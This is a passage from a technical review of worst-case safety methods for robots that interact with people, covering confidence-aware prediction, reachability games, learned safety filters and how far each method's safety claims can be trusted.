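$Q$ is higher for actions on a shorter route, and β controls how strongly the person prefers them. Researchers usually interpret β as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, since a person who seems irrational may know something the robot doesn't.

Suppose the person can walk straight on or step aside, and stepping aside makes the route half a metre longer. With β at 10, the model gives the sidestep a probability of 0.7%. With β at 0.05, the probability is 49%. After each step the robot updates its belief $b$ about β by Bayes' rule:

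$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto P(u_H \mid x_H;\beta)\; b(\beta).$$

If the robot initially assigns the two values equal probability, a single sidestep by the person reduces the probability of the high value from 50% to 1.3%. The robot then predicts a much wider range of movements, whatever the reason for the sidestep. The planner rejects any point on its route where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%.

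Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and played them back to a simulated quadcopter. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The quadcopter that updated β generally kept farther from them than quadcopters with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal the robot didn't know about, all three quadcopters kept similar distances from them, but the one that updated β reached its own goal several seconds sooner. When the model was correct, updating β made little difference.

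*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same idea to the human's forward reachable set. The designer sets the minimum β based on how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against when the model fits badly. According to the paper, the set may change size abruptly if β can take only a few values.

### Is the other driver yielding?

In the model by Fisac and colleagues, the walking person ignores the robot. But drivers respond to each other, and whether a merge is safe often depends on whether the other driver is willing to make room. Tian and colleagues also tested a remedy in their 2021 roundabout study, where the full tube flagged all 15 safe encounters as unsafe. In their model, the human is either a follower, who chooses the best response to the robot's plan, or a leader, who chooses a plan expecting the robot to respond.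 The robot updates its belief about the human's role by comparing the human's last two seconds of driving with what it would expect from each role.

The robot then calculates the probability of each of 200 possible acceleration patterns, each with its own precomputed tube. It combines the tubes, starting with the most probable pattern, until the patterns' probabilities add up to at least 90%. With four patterns at 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, for instance, it would combine the first three tubes and leave out the last. If the last pattern is full acceleration, the robot has no protection against the most dangerous thing the driver could do.

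This method classified 4 of the 15 encounters as unsafe, compared with 9 for the driving modes of Li and colleagues. It also let the robot continue in the encounter where the human stopped 6 metres away. However, the study tested only safe encounters, so it could count only false alarms, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored perfectly.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines the two roles with the confidence parameter β. The robot updates its belief about the driver's role and β together, discards driver trajectories with a probability of 0.001 or less, and uses the most extreme controls in the remaining trajectories as the new bounds on the driver's actions. If neither role explains what the driver is doing, the belief shifts to a low β. All trajectories then become about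 equally likely, and the bounds widen again to the full set.

They simulated 20 encounters with each of three drivers in two places. The cooperative driver played the leader-follower game well, the noisy one played it imperfectly, and the distracted one held the controls constant and ignored the robot. The table shows how often the safety controller overrode the planner, by the paper's measure.

| Driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, updated tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, updated tube |
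|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these encounters ended in a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed β and kept only the roles, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. When they kept β but assumed that drivers ignore the robot, the override rate for the cooperative driver at the roundabout was 24.7, no better than with the full tube. Modeling how drivers yield therefore made the robot more efficient, and checking that model kept the robot safe when the driver did not yield.

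The distracted driver never behaved as the model predicted, so the robot had evidence against the model from the beginning. A driver who follows the model's predictions at first and then departs from them is a harder test.

### A driver who yields for two seconds and then accelerates

Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a human driver's lane at its top speed of 5 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it must start braking at least 2.5 metres before the lane to stop in time. If it keeps going from that point, it needs 2 seconds to clear the lane. The driver has braked at 2 m/s² for 2 seconds and is now 17 metres from the crossing, travelling at 6 m/s. The driver then accelerates at 3 m/s², the car's maximum.

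With the fixed worst case, the robot always allows for this acceleration. Just before the change, the car could cover 6 × 2 + ½ × 3 × 2² = 18 metres while the robot crosses. This is more than 17 metres, so the robot has to stop.

A robot that uses driving modes might extrapolate the driver's average acceleration over the last two seconds. Suppose it assigns averages of −1 m/s² or below to a braking mode, where the car brakes at 1 to 3 m/s². In this mode the car could cover at most 12 − 2 = 10 metres, so the robot may cross. After the driver starts to accelerate, the average takes 0.4 seconds to rise from −2 to −1 m/s², and the robot then switches to a steady mode, with accelerations between −1 and 1 m/s².

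A confidence-aware robot might check every half-second whether the driver is braking. Suppose a yielding driver brakes in 95% of these checks, and a driver who doesn't fit the model brakes in 50%. The robot initially considers the two equally likely, and guards only against braking once the predicted probability of any other action falls below 10%. This probability is 10.7% after three checks in which the driver brakes and 8.2% after four, so the driver has to yield for two seconds. If the driver then accelerates at the fifth check, the probability rises to 24.5%, and the robot guards against the full set of actions again.

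The table shows each method's output for a robot that reaches its last stopping point at the time given. The distances are how far the car could travel in the next two seconds according to each method.

| | Just before the change | 0.2 s after | 0.5 s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's actual distance from the crossing | 17 m | 15.7 m | 13.6 m |
| Fixed worst case | 18 m: stop | 19.2 m: stop | 21 m: stop |
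| Driving mode | 10 m: cross | 11.2 m: cross | 17 m: stop |
| Confidence-aware | 10 m: cross | 11.2 m: cross | 21 m: stop |

If the robot reaches its last stopping point 0.2 seconds after the change, both predictive methods let it cross, and the car hits it. The robot can stop in time only if the driver changes at least 0.4 seconds before the robot reaches that point with the driving modes, or 0.5 seconds with the confidence check. The robot takes half a second to get from that point to the lane, so the driver must change about one second before the robot would enter the lane. If the driver accelerates just after the robot passes its last stopping point, the car hits the robot, and no update to the prediction can prevent it.

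Both predictive methods detect the change at about the same time but respond differently. Half a second after the change, the steady mode allows for at most 1 m/s² of acceleration, but the driver is accelerating at 3 m/s². If the car had been 18 metres away at that moment, the driving-mode robot would have crossed and been hit, while the confidence-aware robot would have stopped.

A longer period of yielding can delay the robot's response. If the driver had braked for five seconds instead of two, the first check after the change would raise the probability of anything but braking to only 5.7%, and the robot would need a second check before it restored the full set. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by giving older observations less weight. The robot can also take warning from the car's measured speed. In this example, the higher speed alone would make the robot stop if it reached its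 last stopping point more than 0.55 seconds after the change, even if it still expected the driver to brake.

Planning for a fixed worst case avoids the collision, but it can also leave both vehicles stuck. If the driver yields, the car stops 8 metres from the crossing while the robot waits at the edge of the lane. The robot, accelerating from rest at 2.5 m/s², needs 2.5 seconds to get clear, and in that time the stationary car could cover 9.4 metres. The robot therefore never crosses unless the driver gives up and goes first.

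### Treating the belief as part of the state

In the example, each calculation takes the current set of human actions as fixed for the next two seconds, although the robot will observe the driver during that time and may change the set. One remedy is to add the robot's belief to the state, next to the positions and speeds. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, do this for a pedestrian whose goal the robot does not know. If $b$ is the robot's belief about the goal, the pedestrian may take any action in the set

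$$\mathcal{U}(x_H,b) = \{\,u_H : P(u_H \mid x_H, b) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The method ignores pedestrian actions with a probability below δ and treats the rest as equally possible. Each action moves the pedestrian and changes the robot's belief, which determines the actions allowed next. The calculation therefore includes what the robot would learn along each possible path.

In one simulated test, the robot's prediction model assumed the pedestrian would walk to one of two goals, but the pedestrian walked straight between them. A standard Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the positions straight ahead, and the robot hit the pedestrian. The new method kept those positions in its prediction, and the robot passed safely. Bansal and colleagues report the same result with a real robot and a real person.

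The method can also show how long a robot must watch someone before it can trust its model. Bansal and colleagues considered a pedestrian who either walks straight with little variation or moves in random directions. The robot starts out 10% confident that the pedestrian is the predictable kind and needs to reach 90%. If the pedestrian is predictable, this takes between 3.2 seconds, if they walk exactly straight, and 11.2 seconds, if they keep veering by 15 degrees. The robot can lose confidence much faster than it gains it. In the crossing example, it took two seconds to rule out acceleration and half a second to allow for it again.

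This calculation predicts only where the pedestrian could go, and leaves out the robot's ability to react. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include both the belief and the robot's reactions in a single game. The human belongs to one of several types θ, such as pedestrian or Segway rider, and each type has its own action set $\mathcal{U}_\theta$. The robot guards against every type to which it gives a probability of at least ε:

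$$\widehat{\mathcal{U}}(x,b) = \bigcup_{\theta\,:\ b(\theta)\,\ge\,\epsilon} \mathcal{U}_\theta(x).$$

Leaving out the robot's goal and the sensor noise, which the full version includes, the recursion for V becomes

$$V(x,b) = \min\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H \in\, \widehat{\mathcal{U}}(x,b)} V(x_{\text{next}}, b_{\text{next}})\,\}.$$

The worst-case human can now try to mislead the robot as well as hit it. For example, the human might act like a harmless type until the robot comes close. But any action that only a dangerous type would take also makes the robot think that type is more likely, which the robot can exploit. In one simulation, a person crossing the road switched between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider to hide which they were. The car deliberately turned left, and the person responded with a movement that only a pedestrian could make. The car then knew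 that the person could not move quickly into its path, so it passed in front.

Hu and colleagues simulated 1,000 crossings with a version of the game simple enough to solve accurately. In one condition, the human took only actions belonging to types at or above the threshold ε, which was 20%. In the other, the human could also take actions belonging to types with a probability as low as 5%.

| Which types the robot guards against | Failures, threshold respected | Failures, threshold broken | Average time, threshold respected |
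|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type only | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| All types above the threshold, as if the set will not change | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
| All types | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| All types above the threshold, allowing for future changes | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

The second and fourth methods use the same threshold. The second fails because it doesn't plan for an unlikely type to become likely again, which is the mistake in the crossing example. The fourth does plan for this, which removed every failure and saved time. But when the human broke the threshold, the two methods failed about equally often, 37 and 33 times in 1,000 trials, and only the robot that guarded against every type had no failures.

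A larger version had 18 state variables and used a learned approximation of V. It failed in 5.7% of trials against a deceptive opponent that respected the threshold, and in 36.4% against one that did not. A robot that guarded against all types failed in only 8.1% of trials against the second opponent, but it did not complete 84.4% of them (including the failures), mostly because it ran out of time. When the human walked to a goal somewhat imprecisely, the Deception Game robot failed in only 0.5% of trials. Designers therefore have to judge how likely the robot is to meet someone who behaves like the deceptive opponent, whether on purpose or by accident.

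### Robots that change what people do

A driver who edges forward at a junction often makes another driver wait. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let a robot influence a human in this way while still planning for the worst the human might do within predicted limits. In their example, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of four objects on a table, two mugs and two bottles. A neural network predicts the human's next second of movement from the recent motion of both arms and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. The robot then assumes that the human's joint forces will stay within the most extreme values found in the sufficiently likely predictions.

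Because the prediction depends on the robot's plan, the robot can choose a plan that narrows the human's likely responses. The average range of human actions was about 8 units out of a possible 20, compared with 12 to 13 when the network did not take the robot's plan as input. In one trial, the robot reached for a bottle that the human also wanted. The human switched to a mug, and the two arms stayed out of each other's way.

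Over 1,000 simulated trials, the influencing robot collided in 1.9% and took 1.9 seconds on average. A robot that planned for the full worst case collided in 1.4% and took 2.6 seconds. The difference in collisions, 19 against 14, is small enough to be due to chance, but the time saving is substantial. The influencing robot's collision rate was about the same, 1.8%, when the human never changed their mind, but doubled to 3.8% when the human always went for the object the robot seemed to want.

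Pandya and colleagues wrote the rule that made their simulated human give way, and trained the network on data generated by that rule. The results therefore show that a robot can exploit a tendency to yield when one exists, but not how often real people would yield to a robot arm. The experiments measure only how quickly the robot reaches an object, not what the human loses by giving up their first choice.

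A robot can also act to learn about the human without trying to change their behaviour. In *Safe Robot Planning Through Reachability Analysis of Human Behaviors*, an undergraduate paper by Wang (2025), a simulated car makes small movements at an intersection to test whether another driver is paying attention. According to Wang, this gives a faster and more accurate answer than watching passively. This test could help with the distracted drivers whom the shield by Inala and colleagues does not cover, provided the robot does so while it still has room to stop.

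### Proofs, probabilities and counts

Several of these papers say that their method reduces caution while preserving safety, but they mean different things by it. Hu and colleagues prove that the robot can reach its goal without a collision if V is at or above zero and the human never takes an action that belongs only to types below the threshold ε. The proof covers changes of belief during the encounter, but only for an exact V. Whether the assumption about the human holds depends on how well the robot's predictor works, and Hu and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing the predictor on a large data set. Rare behaviour is hard to test this way. Lowering ε to zero makes the assumption true for every type on the list, but the robot then has to guard against all of them again.

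Li and colleagues give a probability instead:

$$p_{\text{safety}} = p_{\text{predict}} \times p_{\text{mode}}.$$

If the predictor gives its forecast a probability of 90%, and the forecast has an 80% chance of belonging to the chosen mode, the guarantee holds with a probability of 72%. In the other 28% of cases the robot has no guarantee, though it may still avoid a crash. The formula assumes that the predictor's probabilities are accurate, which a test with perfect predictions cannot check. It also doesn't cover a change of mode, when the robot may be outside the old mode's tube but already inside the new mode's tube.

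The 1% limit used by Fisac and colleagues is approximate because calculating the chance of a collision over a whole trajectory would take too long. The planner instead uses the highest chance at any single moment. A route with a 0.8% chance at each of five moments would pass, although the total could be as high as 4%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but expect the robot to correct its plan as new observations arrive. That works for a slow quadcopter with room to turn aside, but it would not help the delivery robot once it had passed its last stopping point.

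The runs with the updated roundabout and highway tubes had no collisions, but twenty encounters without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14% for that kind of driver. The 1,000 crossings without a failure in the Deception Game are stronger evidence because they limit the failure rate to about 0.3%, though only for humans who respect the threshold.

Pandya and colleagues suggest that a future robot could switch to the full worst-case controller when its predictions become unreliable. Switching would restore the full guarantee only if the robot were still in a state that is safe under the full worst case. A robot that never leaves those states keeps its guarantee even if its predictions are wrong, but it cannot make the crossing at 17 metres. The delivery robot leaves those states when it drives past its last stopping point, and after that its safety depends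 on the driver continuing to yield.

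## Can the game be solved for realistic robots and several people?

In Deception Game, adding the robot's belief to the state protected it against misleading behaviour, but the larger version of that game was too big to solve accurately. Modelling the robot more realistically or adding a second person creates the same difficulty, because each new state variable multiplies the work of solving the game.

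### The cost of a second car

A grid with $N$ points for each of $n$ state variables has $N^n$ points, and the solver must store and update V at each one. Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. X1's seven-variable grid had about 10 million points and took about 70 hours. A second human-driven car adds four variables, two for its relative position and one each for its heading and speed. With the same spacing as for the first car, these multiply the number of points by 13 × 13 × 9 × 9 = 13,689.

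| | One human car | Two human cars |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 7 | 11 |
| Grid points | 10 million | 137 billion |
| Memory for one copy of V, at 4 bytes per point | 40 megabytes | 546 gigabytes |
| Computing time, at X1's speed per point | 70 hours | 109 years |

The true time would be longer, since the solver must also estimate the slope of V in eleven directions at each point instead of seven. With a third human car, the same arithmetic gives about 1.5 million years.

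A finer grid also takes much longer to compute. Halving the spacing in all seven directions multiplies the number of points by 2⁷ = 128. The solver must also halve its time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if information crosses too much of a cell in one step. The computation therefore takes 256 times as long, which would turn X1's 70 hours into about two years.

### One pair at a time

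The remedy that takes the least computation is to treat each human separately. The designer solves the two-car game once, and the robot looks up V for each human nearby, so ten people require ten lookups instead of a grid with dozens of dimensions. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) uses a learned safety function for each pair of robot and obstacle, and smoothly combines these functions for however many moving obstacles the robot detects.

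Pairwise calculations don't protect the robot against people whose actions are dangerous only in combination. An extreme example is a robot between two hostile drivers in a single lane. With enough room in front and behind, the state is safe in each pairwise calculation, yet the two drivers can together close the whole space. Such states are the leaky corners described earlier, and the pairwise values don't reveal them until the robot has no action left that satisfies both safety constraints.

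### Solving the grid inside the control loop

Better hardware and software can make small games much faster to solve. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that handles two, three or four state variables. Its three-variable test is the game of two identical cars from Mitchell's work, solved over a two-second horizon. The table gives solve times on a single workstation graphics card.

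| Game | Points per variable | Total points | Time for one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, three variables | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 ms |
| Two cars, three variables | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms |
| Pursuit game, four variables | 31 | 924,000 | 16.4 ms |
| Pursuit game, four variables | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms |

At 8.9 milliseconds per solution, a robot could re-solve the two-car game about 112 times a second. Robots that update their worst case by watching the human have had to choose among a few solutions computed in advance. With a fast enough solver, they could instead compute a new tube from their latest action bounds or their latest estimate of how slippery the road is. Weekly and Bayen propose this use but have not tested it. They say the most direct test would compare a robot that recomputes its tube while the disturbances change with one that relies on a stored solution.

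The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 51 points per variable, X1's seven-variable model would need about 900 billion points. One copy of V would take 3.6 terabytes, and the graphics card has 20 gigabytes. For more than four variables, Weekly and Bayen recommend splitting the problem up or learning an approximation.

Their comparison with an existing solver also shows how much a grid result can depend on numerical details. In the four-variable game, their tube was at first 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the other program's because the two programs handled the edge of the grid differently and added different amounts of numerical smoothing. Once the settings matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. A tube that is too small classifies some unsafe states as safe, so a designer would want to know which setting is more accurate before relying on either.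 Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band around the computed boundary as uncertain.

### Training a network to satisfy the equation

A neural network can represent V without a grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. The training program computes the network's value and slopes at random states and times and puts them into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The training loss is the difference between the equation's two sides, which would be zero for an exact V. The program adjusts the network to reduce this loss. Memory depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points. The equation still contains the minimum over the human's actions, so the network approximates the value of the same worst-case game.

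With training, the designer loses control over the error, because the program checks only the states it samples, whereas a grid solver updates every point. The average loss can be small even if V has the wrong sign in a narrow region that the samples missed. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves, under technical assumptions, that the learned V converges uniformly to the true one as the loss approaches zero. But real training stops at some loss above zero, and the designer can't tell from this limit result how wrong V is when training stops.

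Derajić limits the damage by having the network learn less. Since V is never above $l$, it can be written as

$$V(x) = l(x) - c(x),\qquad c(x)\ge 0.$$

The robot measures $l$ directly, and the network supplies only the correction $c$, which cannot be negative. A state that already overlaps a detected obstacle therefore can't be classified as safe, however bad the network is, but a state where a collision is unavoidable and hasn't happened yet still can be. In the car-following example, a robot with no delay needs 8.3 metres behind a human who may brake at 8 m/s². At a gap of 5 metres, the correct value is 5 − 8.3 = −3.3. If the network's correction is only 4, the value is 5 − 4 = +1, and the robot follows too closely.

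The networks also need correct values to learn from. For most of his methods, Derajić computed these with a grid solver, which limited him to small models. His last method uses a tree search instead. In many models the best action is always an extreme one, as with the car that turns fully left or fully right, so the search tries only sequences of extreme actions. It produced training values for systems with up to 13 state variables.

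### Learning V from trial runs

Reinforcement learning doesn't even require the equations of motion in usable form. A simulated robot tries actions, and a network called a critic learns V from what happens. But *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing in the recursion for V forces successive estimates towards the right answer.

Suppose a robot is parked 2 metres from a wall and stays there, so the next state is the same as this one. The correct value is 2. If the critic starts with −5, the recursion gives min{2, −5} = −5, and the wrong value confirms itself for ever. A grid solver avoids this by starting from $V = l$, but a network can start anywhere. The usual solution is to add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

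$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma\,\min\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} V(f(x,u_R,u_H))\,\}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the first update gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.3, and the next gives −3.67. Each update shrinks the error by a tenth, so the estimate converges to 2.

The discount also understates distant danger. Suppose the signed distance stays at 2 metres for $k$ steps and then falls to −1 whatever the robot does. The true value is −1 throughout, but the discounted value is $2 - 3\gamma^k$. This is negative only in the last three steps before the collision when $\gamma$ = 0.9, and in the last forty when $\gamma$ = 0.99. In earlier states the discounted value is positive even though the robot is certain to crash. Designers therefore usually raise $\gamma$ towards 1 as training proceeds.

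Learning is also slow because each update passes information about a crash back by only one step. Chen and colleagues instead train the critic on the worst moment over a randomly chosen number of steps, averaging 100 in their main setting. They tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and measured how often the critic classified a state as safe when the recorded run later became unsafe.

| Test | One-step discounted learning | Learning over many steps |
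|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Balance and moving obstacles, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Balance while people push it, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Balls thrown at it, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% |

The improvement is large, but on the real robot the better critic still missed almost a third of the dangerous states in the test with balls. The critic also solves a narrower problem than the game, because it predicts what will happen if the robot keeps following its current controller against pushes and balls like those in the training runs. In this recursion, the robot does not choose its best evasive action and no opponent chooses the worst throw.

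### A robot trained against a learned opponent

To keep the human in the recursion, a designer can train a second policy to cause crashes. ISAACS, a method from 2023, and *MAGICS* both work this way. In outline, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The simulator places the robot and the human in some starting state.
2. The robot's policy picks an action. The adversary, which plays the human, sees that action and picks its own.
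3. The simulator computes the next state, and the program stores what happened along with the signed distance $l$.
4. The critic moves its estimate towards a target computed from the discounted recursion. If $l$ is 3, the critic's value for the next state is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.
5. The program adjusts the robot's policy to raise the critic's values and the adversary's policy to lower them.

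After many rounds, the robot has a backup policy trained against an opponent that was itself trained to find the policy's weaknesses. A safety filter called a gameplay filter can then simulate a match between the two before approving an action from the usual controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses MAGICS to train its robots' backup policies in a game with 62 observed quantities and 12 action variables. A grid with only two points for each observed quantity would have more than four billion billion points.

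The result depends on how good the adversary is. The exact recursion uses the worst of all human actions, but the critic sees only the action that the adversary's policy $\pi_H$ selects, and

$$\max_{u_R} V(f(x,u_R,\pi_H(x,u_R)))\ \ge\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} V(f(x,u_R,u_H)).$$

If the adversary misses the worst action, the left side is too high, and the recursion passes the error back to earlier states. In the braking game, for example, the human can force a collision by braking when the gap is 1 metre and the closing speed is 2, so V is 0. If the adversary has never learned to brake, the robot has time to stop with 1 metre to spare, so the critic learns a value of 1 and the robot wrongly appears safe.

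A poor robot policy causes the opposite error, since it crashes in states that a better policy could have survived. A learned V can therefore be too high in some states and too low in others. Testing against the same adversary will not reveal where V is too high. A designer can instead freeze the robot's policy and train a new adversary from scratch. If the new adversary causes a crash from a supposedly safe state, the claim about that state was wrong. If it fails, the state may still be unsafe, because the new adversary may also have missed the worst action.

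*MAGICS* proves that its training converges, but only locally. Small changes to the adversary's policy would not make it more dangerous, but a completely different kind of attack might. For example, an adversary that has learned to cut in well from the left may never have tried braking in front.

The result of a safety test depends on which actions the adversary is allowed as much as on how well it chooses among them. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot whose state is described by 36 numbers jumps across a 25-centimetre gap while a trained adversary pushes its body in simulation. The adversary can push from any direction with a force of up to 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kilograms. The paper's filter landed the robot safely significantly more often than the two alternatives tested. Because the adversary could only push, this result doesn't cover a person who walks into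 the landing area.

### Searching for the worst deviation from a prediction

All the methods so far try to find V for every state the robot might meet. A planner can instead look for a plan that only has to work from the current state. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025), the robot has a cost that rises as it gets farther from its goal or nearer to the human. It looks for the plan with the lowest cost, assuming the human responds with whatever raises that cost most.

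The method begins with a simplified game with linear motion and a quadratic cost. Standard equations solve this game quickly and give a first plan for each side. A random search then improves both plans in the original game. An inner loop makes small random changes to the human's plan and keeps those that raise the cost, while an outer loop changes the robot's plan and keeps those that lower it. Both loops occasionally accept a worse plan so that the search doesn't get stuck on the first reasonable answer. The robot repeats the search at every time step.

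The designer limits how far the human may depart from a prediction. If $\hat w$ is the predicted sequence of human actions and $w$ the sequence under consideration, the search requires

$$\lVert \hat w - w\rVert^2 \le \lambda .$$

This limit is shared across all steps of the plan. Suppose the actions are velocities in metres per second and $\lambda$ is 1. The human can then deviate by 1 metre per second in a single step, or by about 0.32 in each of ten steps, but not by 1 in all ten. The limit allows a brief lunge or a slow drift, but probably not a person turning around and walking the other way. In simulations with one to ten people, a larger $\lambda$ kept the robot farther from them and made its path longer.

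Christie and Losey compared their method with two linear-quadratic methods and an exact solution, averaging over 100 simulations in each setting. When the problem was linear-quadratic, all four reached similar costs. In a driving task and in a task with two robot arms and 26 state variables, their method reached lower costs than the two linear-quadratic methods. It also needed the least computing time in all three settings. The exact solution took over an hour for the driving task and was infeasible to compute for the arms.

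The simulated humans in these comparisons pursued their own goals somewhat imprecisely and did not try to obstruct the robot, so the results provide little evidence about the worst case. The random search is also not guaranteed to find the worst human response in a limited number of attempts. The outer loop scores each change to the robot's plan against the human's reply to an earlier plan, and it does not compute a new reply after the last change. A plan can therefore look better than it is, as it can with a weak adversary. The method also adds up the cost over time, so, unlike with V, a comfortable journey can outweigh a collision.

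In the test with people, 24 participants walked around a room collecting Lego blocks to build a tower while a small drone circled it. Each spent five minutes with a drone using the new method and five with one using iLQ, the better of the two approximations, without knowing which was which. The drone using the new method came within half a metre of the person significantly less often, and participants rated it safer and more attentive. It also completed somewhat more circuits, although that difference could have been due to chance. The study did not include a filter based on a backward reachable tube, so it shows an advantage over another fast approximation but not over the worst-case game itself.

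### Learning what is unsafe from camera images

The methods above assume that the robot knows its state, but outside the laboratory it often has only camera images. Researchers have therefore begun to train latent safety filters, which use a neural network to condense the images into a list of numbers and learn V as a function of those numbers.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets a user state the constraint in words, such as avoiding the milk box and the wine bottle. A simulated robot arm had to put a block in place or wipe a dirty patch without touching the named objects. The table shows the share of 50 test scenes that ended in a collision.

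| Filter | Placing a block | Wiping a surface |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% |
| One filter for all constraints, exact positions | 46% | 48% |
| One filter for all constraints, camera images | 46% | 72% |

The filter helped, but the robot still collided in nearly half the scenes or more. The filter also made the robot less useful, reducing successful placements from 100% to 40% with camera images. Tabbara and colleagues say their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the constraint.

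They trained it with exact distances from the simulator, which a robot in a kitchen would not have. They also tested whether eleven vision-language models could judge from an image whether something had gone wrong, using 250 failures and 250 harmless scenes. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures. If $l$ came from such a model, the model's mistakes would carry over into V, because a robot can't learn to avoid a failure that is labelled as harmless in its training data.

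Even with perfect vision, this work would still be limited by its recursion, which is the one for a robot and a fixed obstacle. It takes the maximum over the robot's actions, with no minimum over a human's. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses the same recursion to train one filter for several two-armed robots, and the filter reduced collisions on a robot it had not been trained on. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses it for a robot hand. Leaving the human out is reasonable in both cases, since the tasks involve objects that do not move by themselves. But papers describe all of these filters in the language of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, so a reader could easily assume that they cover the worst a person might do.

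Adding people to the training scenes would not by itself change this. The critic minimises squared error, so it learns the average of the outcomes it has seen. In the lane change from the beginning, where one human in a hundred cuts in, the critic would learn the expected gap of 11.87 metres for keeping speed. It would learn the worst-case gap of −1 metre only if the recursion included an opponent who chose the cut-in.

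| Work | Robot in the recursion | Opponent in the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly and Bayen | Best action | Worst action |
| *Turning Safety into Competence* | Learned policy | Learned policy |
| *Winning a Won Game* | Learned policy | Learned pushes up to 30 N |
| Tabbara and colleagues, both papers | Learned policy | None |
| *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* | Learned policy | None |
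| Chen and colleagues | Existing controller | None |

### Proof, certificate or success rate

A solution on a grid supports the strongest claim because it covers every state on the grid and every human action within the bounds, including actions that nobody has recorded. The solution has a numerical error that shrinks as the grid gets finer. The claim also depends on the model of the vehicles, as X1's slow steering showed.

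After learning, a designer can measure the error on new runs and obtain a statistical certificate. *CrossSafe*, by Tabbara and colleagues, mentions that several groups use conformal prediction to do this. Suppose the designer simulates 999 new runs and scores each one for safety, as *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) does for its filter. If the score is the smallest distance that occurred during the run, subtracting it from the learned V at the start shows how much too high V was. Say the tenth-largest of these errors is 0.4 metres. Another run drawn in the same way then has at most a 1% chance of a larger error. If the robot treats only starting states with a learned V above 0.4 as safe, the chance that a run starts in such a state and still ends in a collision is at most 1%.

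The certificate covers only runs drawn in the same way as the original 999, with the same simulator, starting states and simulated human. If that human was a weak adversary, the certificate holds only for encounters with weak adversaries. It can be worthless for a different driver even if the statistics are correct. Very low collision rates also take many runs to certify. A designer needs about 30,000 runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in one.

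A success rate from a set of tests is weaker still, mainly because the tests are usually few and the designer has often tuned the method on similar scenes. In the block-placing task, the filter that worked from images reduced the number of scenes with collisions from 38 to 23 out of 50, a drop too large to put down to luck. Tabbara and colleagues also tested separate filters for each object, which resulted in collisions in 28 scenes, but the difference of five could easily be chance. Even 50 scenes without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6%, and none of these scenes contained a person.
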